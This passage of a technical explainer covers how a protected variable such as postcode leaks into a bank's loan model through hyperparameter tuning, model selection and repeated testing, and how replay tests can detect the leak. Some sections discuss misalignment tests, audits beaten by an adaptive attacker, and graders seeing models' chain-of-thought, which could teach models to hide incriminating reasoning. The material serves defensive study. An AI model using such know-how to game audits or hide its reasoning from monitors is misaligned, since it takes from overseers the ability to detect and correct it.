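| No penalty | 38.82% | 43.95% | 64.73% |
| Strength 5 | 51.15% | 45.99% | 59.28% |
| Strength 12 | 55.37% | 44.20% | 54.24% |

Someone choosing by the overall test score would pick a strength of 12. That raises the test score by 16.6 points, but almost none of the gain comes from the questions that are hard to guess, and accuracy on data like the training set falls by 10.5 points. Someone choosing by the score on the hard-to-guess questions would pick a strength of 5. Setting this one number is enough to bring into training the information that the test answers are reversed, and a reader of the training code couldn't tell how the number was chosen.

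The researchers recommend holding out 8,000 training examples and testing the same trained model on both those examples and the test set. Most earlier work instead retrained each method on another dataset with more balanced answers. This hid the loss because these methods have less imbalance to reverse there.

### How much can one choice out of 100 do?

Choosing one of 100 runs provides at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Those few bits can matter even for a network with millions of weights. If the runs' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

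| Number of runs | Information in the choice, at most | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 3.9 |

The searches described above were about this size. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues considered three combinations of learning rate and regularisation, three lengths for the first stage and up to 300 stopping points. If they also tried three values for the number of repetitions, they had up to 8,100 options, or at most 13 bits. Changing the score used to choose among these options raised worst-group accuracy from 62.5% to 86.7%.

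So few bits can matter this much because training has already produced models that differ, and the choice only has to pick one. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of runs, picking one of N runs can raise its probability to at most N × p. With 100 runs to choose from, a behaviour found in one run in 10,000 can reach a probability of at most 1%. But if one run in 20 has it, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 does, and choosing by a score that favours the behaviour will pick a run that has it.

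McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that training runs can differ widely even when they score almost the same on the usual test. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average.

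The researchers then used sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut, assuming that a second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". Accuracy on examples like this ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies. Choosing a copy by its score on the usual test would therefore leave this behaviour largely to chance. Choosing the copy that did best on these examples could change the behaviour a great deal while lowering accuracy on the usual test by at most 1.2 points.

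*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found similar gaps in larger models. One version of the 30-billion-parameter model OPT, chosen for its performance on data like its training set, scored 86.0% on one test of sentence meaning and 49.7% on another. Performance on unfamiliar tests oscillated for OPT but not for OLMo2, another model family, so which saved version is kept probably matters more for some models than for others.

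The bank's loan models may, like the copies of BERT, have nearly equal repayment scores but differ more elsewhere. Suppose that across 100 runs the repayment and branch forecast errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 in the same units. If the bank keeps the run with the lowest sum of the two errors, that run will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean on the branch forecast but only 0.25 standard deviations better on repayment. The choice then depends almost entirely on the postcode-dependent part of the score, even though the two errors have equal weight in the sum.

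How much this changes the loan scores depends on how the branch forecast's accuracy correlates with them across runs. If its correlation with the gap between districts' loan scores is 0.3, the winning network's gap will on average be 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations larger than in a typical run. If the correlation is zero, choosing the winner doesn't change the gap on average.

Selection is still much weaker than gradient descent when many features have to change together. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 independent features. The best of 100 runs has a total score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but this is only a quarter of a standard deviation per feature. Gradient training that raised every feature by one standard deviation would raise the total by ten of its own standard deviations. The bank would have to train about 10²³ models to find a run that good by chance.

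### Many small answers

The 6.6-bit limit applies to a single choice among runs that are already fixed. In practice, developers look at the results, change something and try again, so the validation scores shape the later runs as well as the final choice. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis.

Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 1,000 yes/no validation examples. The best will score about 55% by luck, even though each model's true accuracy is 50%. Now suppose a developer asks only whether each model scored above 50%, reverses the answers of those that did not, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The combined model will score about 79% on the same examples, although its accuracy on new ones is still 50%. Choosing the best model used 10 bits of information from the validation results, while the vote used up to 1,000, one for each model.

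To limit how much it learns about particular people during a search, the bank should therefore count how many times it consults the validation set, as well as how many models it trains. A developer who looks at one final ranking learns much less than one who checks a dashboard after every run.

Adding noise to the answers gives a formal limit. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result:

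probability of a result with the original data ≤ e^ε × probability with one record changed + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues explain that this stability also protects against adaptive overfitting, because a procedure that hardly responds to any single record can't fit the accidents of a particular sample. Ordinarily, the cost in privacy grows with the number of questions. If the questions ask only whether a result passes a threshold, and both the result and the threshold have noise added, the cost depends mainly on how often the answer is yes. A developer can then test many changes cheaply as long as few of them succeed.

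They used this idea in a method that repeatedly finds a group with poor predictions and corrects them. Its guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of training examples, compared with n^(−1/3) for the method it builds on. Ignoring smaller factors, halving the guaranteed error takes 5.7 times as much data instead of 8 times. The noise that improves this guarantee doesn't always improve the model, though. In a simulation with groups of unequal size, a version without the noise did slightly better than the private one.

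Private tuning would not keep postcodes out of the bank's model, because its guarantee covers single records. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one applicant's postcode can change the probability of choosing any given settings by a factor of at most 1.11. If 100 applicants' postcodes change, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to matter in practice. A difference in repayment between two large districts is a pattern across thousands of records, and tuning has to respond to patterns of that size to be useful.

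### Is it safer to select on a measure than to train on it?

AI safety researchers disagree about how to use tests for misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training a model to pass such a test may teach it to pass without removing the unintended goals. Some argue that developers can avoid this by keeping the test out of training and using it to accept or reject finished models.

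The argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test gives the right result 90% of the time for aligned and misaligned models alike. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of them also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test.

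Now suppose the developer adds the test to the loss, and any misaligned model needs only a small weight change to pass. Gradient descent can make that change without making the model aligned. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. Rejecting finished models avoids this because it doesn't use the test to update any model's weights.

Supporters of the argument accept that its strength depends on how many ideas work and how much more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. Supporters also accept that real model selection differs from the example, since developers usually look for the highest score and use earlier results to decide what to try next.

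Critics reply that training on a measure can also make good models more common. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times as likely aligned models are to pass. In the first example, which uses selection alone, the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or 50%. If training on the test raises the share of aligned models to 40% but leaves them only twice as likely to pass as the others, the odds are 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, or 57%, which is better than selection alone. If training makes all models equally likely to pass, the figure is 40%, which is worse.

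The critics also object that training ideas are not independent. The same people devise them under the same assumptions, so a long run of failures suggests that the whole list is bad. Suppose it is equally likely that none of the ideas work or that 20% do. The expected share that work is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail before one passes, that model's chance is only about 19%.

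The critics are right that neither approach is better in every case. For a single pass/fail check on a few models, selection has an advantage because no gradient pushes a model towards the nearest way of passing. A longer search reduces that advantage. On VQA-CP, repeated tuning on a measure favoured methods that exploited how the test was built, even without any gradient from the test answers.

The bank faces the same trade-off if it tests its loan models for differences between districts. Rejecting a model that fails the test uses postcodes only weakly, and the test stays informative. Searching thousands of settings for the smallest measured difference uses them much more strongly, and the chosen model's result will partly reflect luck in the validation sample.

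### Choices nobody records

People also act as an outer loop when they decide which ideas to pursue, and they rarely record those decisions. If 20 research teams each try 50 versions of a method on the same public test and only the best version becomes well known, the field has selected one version from 1,000. That is the same 10 bits of selection as an automated search of that size, even if each team was careful.

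Researchers' knowledge of a test can also influence how they design a method. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reports that most methods for VQA-CP relied, deliberately or inadvertently, on knowing how its designers had divided the questions. Some used a question's opening words, which were the basis for the division. The paper argues that pressure to publish top scores encourages this, and that few researchers repeat their experiments with different random seeds, even when the differences between methods are small enough to be due to chance.

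Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided reusing settings from previous papers because other researchers might have chosen them using group labels. They also proposed a method with no settings of its own to tune, so its price of unawareness is 1. It splits training examples into two groups by how their losses change during a first training run, then repeats examples from the smaller group until the groups are the same size. Among methods without group labels, it had the best worst-group accuracy on four of the five datasets with known biases and tied for the best on CelebA. The method removes the developer's choice among settings, but researchers still had to choose its design.

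An analyst at the bank might recommend one loan model over another because its map of forecast branch demand looks more sensible. Another analyst might copy the regularisation strength from an older model whose branch head was attached. Either decision lets postcodes influence which loan model the bank uses, and neither would appear in a record of the training run.

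## What would make the separation hold, and how could it be tested?

The separation holds if the excluded variable has no route into the shared network's training or into the decisions made around it. The bank can easily close most of these routes, then check the result by shuffling the postcodes and training again, but neither the safeguards nor the check deals with proxies for postcode.

### A safeguard for each route

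| Open route | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Train the head after freezing the shared network, or give it a separate network | A later branch forecast, or a second network to run |
| Shared optimiser or cap on updates | Optimise and clip the two parts separately | A few lines of code |
| Batch statistics | Normalise each applicant without using the rest of the batch | Some retuning |
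| The head's output | Keep it out of the main model's inputs, targets, weights and data filters | Any help the head could have given |
| Tuning, stopping and model selection | Fix the rules in advance, using repayment error alone | Often a worse model for small groups |
| Older models | Start from new weights and train on actual repayments | The benefit of earlier training |

Training the head last does the most to maintain the separation. The bank tunes its settings, trains its candidate models, picks one by repayment error and freezes it, then trains the branch head. No branch forecast exists while the bank makes those decisions, so none can affect them. The forecast should lose little accuracy, because a detached head does not improve the shared network even when they are trained together.

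This order doesn't work if the main model needs the head's output during training, as An and colleagues' robot did. The bank also has to retrain the head whenever it updates the loan model. And the branch forecast can again influence the loan model if the bank chooses next year's loan settings because they gave a good forecast this year.

A separate network lets the bank train both models at once, but it protects only the weights. The bank could still keep whichever pair of models had the best combined score.

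Fixing the selection rules in advance can lower worst-group accuracy. Every method that Idrissi and colleagues tested did worse on this measure when they chose models without group labels. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, avoided much of this loss. They trained an image network without labels, fitted a simple classifier to its features, and used that classifier's predictions in place of group labels to correct the main model and to choose among versions of it. Accuracy on CelebA's worst group was 86.5%, compared with 88.1% for the best method in their comparison that used real group labels only for selection.

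The bank shouldn't copy this. The predictions were useful because they tracked the groups, so choosing a loan model by a similar score would bring a proxy for postcode back into the search.

### Changing the objective instead of the gradient

A stop-gradient changes how a gradient-based optimiser responds to the score, but not the score itself. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change the score by removing the effect that passes through a protected variable, so gradient descent, an evolution strategy and a population-based search can all optimise the same altered objective.

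Let a be an action that an agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z the protected variable. Z_a is the value Z would take after a, and Z_ā is the value it would take after ā. If U is the total reward, then:

ordinary objective = U(a, Z_a)

path-specific objective = U(a, Z_ā)

In words, the designers score each action as though the protected variable had followed its default course. Everything else responds to the action as usual. (The full definition subtracts the reward for the default action, which doesn't change the ranking, and assumes a fixed rule for the agent's later actions.)

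In Farquhar and colleagues' main example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path. The robot can push that person into a river, which earns no reward in itself.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective scores the same plan as though the person were still blocking the short path. The plan then earns 0, so the agent takes the long path for 1. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the default position is "in the river", and the agent takes the short path.

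So the agent has no incentive to change the protected variable but still responds to it. This isn't enough for the bank, which wants the variable to have no influence at all.

In the three-weight example where the detached branch's forecast multiplies the main loss, backpropagation gave a slope of −12 when v = 1, while direct measurement gave about −9.9. If the forecast is held at its default value of 3 while θ varies, the weighted loss is 4.32 at θ = 0.9 and 1.92 at θ = 1.1. The measured slope is then also −12, so both kinds of optimiser get the same slope.

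The postcode still affects the slope, though. When v = 4, the default forecast is 6 and the slope is −24. To remove that influence too, the bank has to choose a default that doesn't depend on postcodes, such as 1 for every applicant. The slope is then −4 for either value of v and either kind of optimiser.

### What the designers have to know

The method needs a causal graph that shows what the action affects and which effects pass through the protected variable. If the graph leaves out a path through that variable, the objective still rewards the agent for using it. Designers also need to observe the protected variable, at least partly, and to estimate its default course. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, predicting how the variable would change by itself, or holding it at its current value.

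Experiments alone can't supply these estimates over more than one step. Suppose an action changes S, which affects both the reward and Z. The calculation uses the new value of S to work out the reward and the default value of S to work out Z, but no real experiment can give S both values at once. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions.

This is easy inside a training program, because the bank can set the branch forecast to any number and recompute the score. It is much harder for effects in the outside world, such as how refusing loans in a district changes later applicants' ability to repay.

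Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' study. They protected users' interests but allowed the site to affect who returned. In one version, the outer loop scored each network as though users' interests had never changed from their starting values. Interests drifted less than under the ordinary score, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, reduced drift at first but increased it later.

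Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused it. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the agent's ordinary behaviour does little damage. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a similar problem with a method of this type for agents that people may need to shut down. The agent has no incentive to influence the shutdown instruction, but it also has no incentive to inform the person who gives that instruction.

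Every loop that optimises the model also has to use the altered objective. *MONA* (2025) proves that its agents have an incentive to control the present state but none to control later ones, because their objective covers only immediate reward and an overseer's approval. If developers then chose among such agents by long-term reward, this outer loop of selection would reintroduce the incentive to control later states.

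### Replaying one training run

The bank can test its safeguards directly. If postcodes have no route into the shared weights, training with the wrong postcodes should produce exactly the same weights. The first stage of the test has three steps:

1. Train twice with the same seeds and data, and confirm that the final shared weights match bit for bit.
2. Shuffle the postcodes among the applicants, train again, and compare the weights with the earlier ones.
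3. Remove the stop-gradient on purpose and confirm that shuffling now changes the weights, which shows that the test can detect a leak.

The shuffle has to include everything computed from a postcode, such as the distance to the nearest branch. The bank should also shuffle before training starts. If the program shuffles with the random-number generator it uses for training, every later draw may change, and the test will then fail even if the separation holds.

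The first step is harder than it looks because computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

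Identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software versions or types of machine, according to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used training library PyTorch. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that uses repeatable operations where they exist and reports an error where they don't. The bank should also keep the number of processors the same, because Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, got different results when they trained a language model on four processors instead of two, with everything else unchanged.

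The cost depends on how widely the result has to be repeatable.

| What has to match | Extra training time |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same set-up | About 2% in one large-scale system |
| Runs on two makers' processors and with different numbers of them | 11.8% to 60.5% in CertiSum's larger tests |
| Runs on ordinary processors and on NVIDIA and Apple graphics chips | 5.2 to 6.8 times the usual time |

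The first two figures come from Rhyner and colleagues. The third comes from *OPEN-1B*, in which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose training outsiders can replay exactly. The bank needs only the least demanding kind. The method can also work at a much larger scale. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made their whole training system deterministic.

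### What a mismatch means

If the weights match in the first step but not in the second, postcodes or something computed from them affected training. This test would catch many of the leaks in the earlier examples, including a second attached head, a shared cap on updates, a forecast used to weight the main loss, and batches sorted by district.

The first difference between the runs is the one that helps locate the fault. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a tool that compares two training runs operation by operation and finds the first point where they disagree. ByteDance used it to diagnose more than twenty problems in its training runs, cutting debugging time from days to minutes. In the bank's case, the first difference might be in the clipping step.

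The size of the difference in final weights shows very little. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks deterministically after slightly changing one network in each pair. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two diverge. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could store produced about as much variation in performance as any other source of randomness. A harmless rounding difference and a serious leak could therefore leave the final weights equally far apart.

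A full replay takes as much computation as the original training, so the bank may prefer to test single steps. Donaghy and colleagues saved their model every 100 steps and published a digital fingerprint of each step, so that many outside auditors could each check a small part of the run. The bank could start from a saved state, shuffle the postcodes for one update and compare the results. It would also have to replace the head's saved weights, because those already carry information from earlier postcodes. Testing a sample of steps could still miss a leak that occurs only in unusual batches.

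Even a full replay misses anything that shuffling leaves unchanged. For example, shuffling a postcode-based number among applicants doesn't change its average. The replay also takes the starting weights, settings and stopping time as given, so it can't show whether postcodes influenced them.

### Replaying the whole search

The second stage tests those choices. The bank repeats its entire search, including the steps that set the learning rate, stopped each run and discarded weak candidates, but shuffles the postcodes whenever it computes a score. It then compares the selected model with the original choice. If the search is deterministic and no score depends on postcodes, the two models must be the same.

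One shuffle may not be enough, because a score can depend on postcodes and still produce the same winner after they are shuffled. If a leak changes the winner in 30% of shuffles, a single shuffle would miss it 70% of the time, but ten would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

This takes less work if the first stage shows that shuffling doesn't change the shared weights. The bank can then reuse every loan model it has already trained, and only has to retrain the branch heads and recompute the scores. It needs new loan models only if the shuffled scores lead the search to try different settings.

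Repeated shuffles can also show whether a leak matters. For each selected model, the bank measures the score gap between applicants from different districts who are equally likely to repay. If the real postcodes acted only as noise, the original search would give a larger gap than each of 19 shuffled searches about one time in 20.

*EvoQuantLab* (2026) uses a similar method for financial research. It fixes a scrambling rule in advance, repeats a search on scrambled data with the same number of trials, and records the best score from each repetition. If the real search does no better than the scrambled ones, its best result may be luck.

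The second stage can't replay decisions that nobody recorded. If an analyst narrowed the range of settings after seeing a map of branch demand, every shuffled search would start from that same range, so the test would pass even if the map had influenced the analyst's choice.

### Why a probe doesn't settle it, and why proxies pass

A probe that recovers postcodes from the shared network doesn't show that the stop-gradient failed, because the network can learn the same information from the main task. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained an image network without group labels, yet a classifier on its features tracked the groups well enough to be used in place of the labels.

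The replay test is clearer. If the original and shuffled runs produce identical shared weights, a probe will recover the applicants' real postcodes equally well from both networks, so any postcode information it finds can't have come from the branch head's use of postcodes in the original run.

For the same reason, the replay test can't detect proxies. Shuffling the postcode column doesn't change any applicant's income, credit history or repayment record, so these are still correlated with the applicant's real district. In the earlier example, where an input has a correlation of 0.9 with v, training would end at a weight of 0.9 in both runs, so the test would pass.

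Passing both stages therefore shows only that postcodes didn't enter through the routes the bank blocked. To find out whether the loan scores treat districts equally, the bank still has to test the scores themselves, using the real postcodes.

### When a failed test leads to another attempt

Suppose the bank tests its scores, finds a gap between districts, and keeps changing settings and retesting until a model passes. The bank is then using the test to choose which model to keep, so the test has become part of the outer loop that the bank was trying to protect. Because the test result depends on postcodes, they now influence that choice.

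This is less of a problem for the first stage of the replay test. If that stage fails, the bank can find the faulty line of code, fix it and repeat the test. The result depends on whether postcodes changed the weights, and it carries almost no information about which districts repay. A test of the finished scores does carry that information, and using it to choose between models can favour one that passed by luck.

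Suppose the test passes 10% of bad models and each attempt is independent. If every model the bank tries is bad, the chance that at least one passes is 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. The bank can keep that chance down by setting a limit on the number of attempts before it sees the first result. It could also make the test stricter in proportion to the number of attempts it allows.

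Releasing less information from each test helps. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulated an attacker that saw only a model's audit score and used it to choose the next change. The attacker beat the audit in all 20 runs when it could query the same audit data repeatedly and see the full score. It failed in all 20 when the auditors drew a fresh sample for each score. Rounding the scores or releasing only one score also kept the overfitting below the threshold.

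*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) combines pass/fail answers with a strict limit on errors. After three answers there are at most eight possible histories, and a developer's next model could depend on any of them. The method divides the permitted error among all of these histories, so the limit holds however the developer reacts. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that in experiments with self-improving AI agents, this reduced the share of wrongly accepted changes from as much as 20.7% to zero.

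The same paper notes that studies of ImageNet and of Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, found less overfitting from repeated testing than worst-case theory predicts. Strict limits matter most when an automated search can run many tests and see detailed scores.

### Tests in reserve and outside testers

The bank can also reserve some applicants' records for a final test, but unused records run out. *FAER* (2026), a study of how to choose training examples for a mathematics model, needed 512 unused problems from a public test for its final check, but earlier evaluations had used 973 of the 1,319 problems, leaving only 346.

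A reserved test is most useful if it can catch failures that the first test misses. In the earlier example of tests for misalignment, a model that passed one test had a 50% chance of being aligned. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests combining several independent tests. If a second, independent test is also right 90% of the time, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. That chance would be lower if the two tests made the same mistakes, as with two measures of the district gap based on the same applicants. A test also stops being reserved if the bank goes back to tuning after failing it.

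Outside testers can help because developers don't always know what reaches their training signal. OpenAI had a policy against grading its models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because grading it might teach them to hide incriminating thoughts. It later discovered that graders had seen that reasoning in some training runs for released models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, and adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

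For the bank, an outside tester could hold the reserved records, run the agreed tests and report only whether each model passed. The tester should count every attempt, including models that the bank abandons. If the bank could hire a new tester after each failure, the count would restart each time, so one body, such as the regulator, has to keep the count across all testers.
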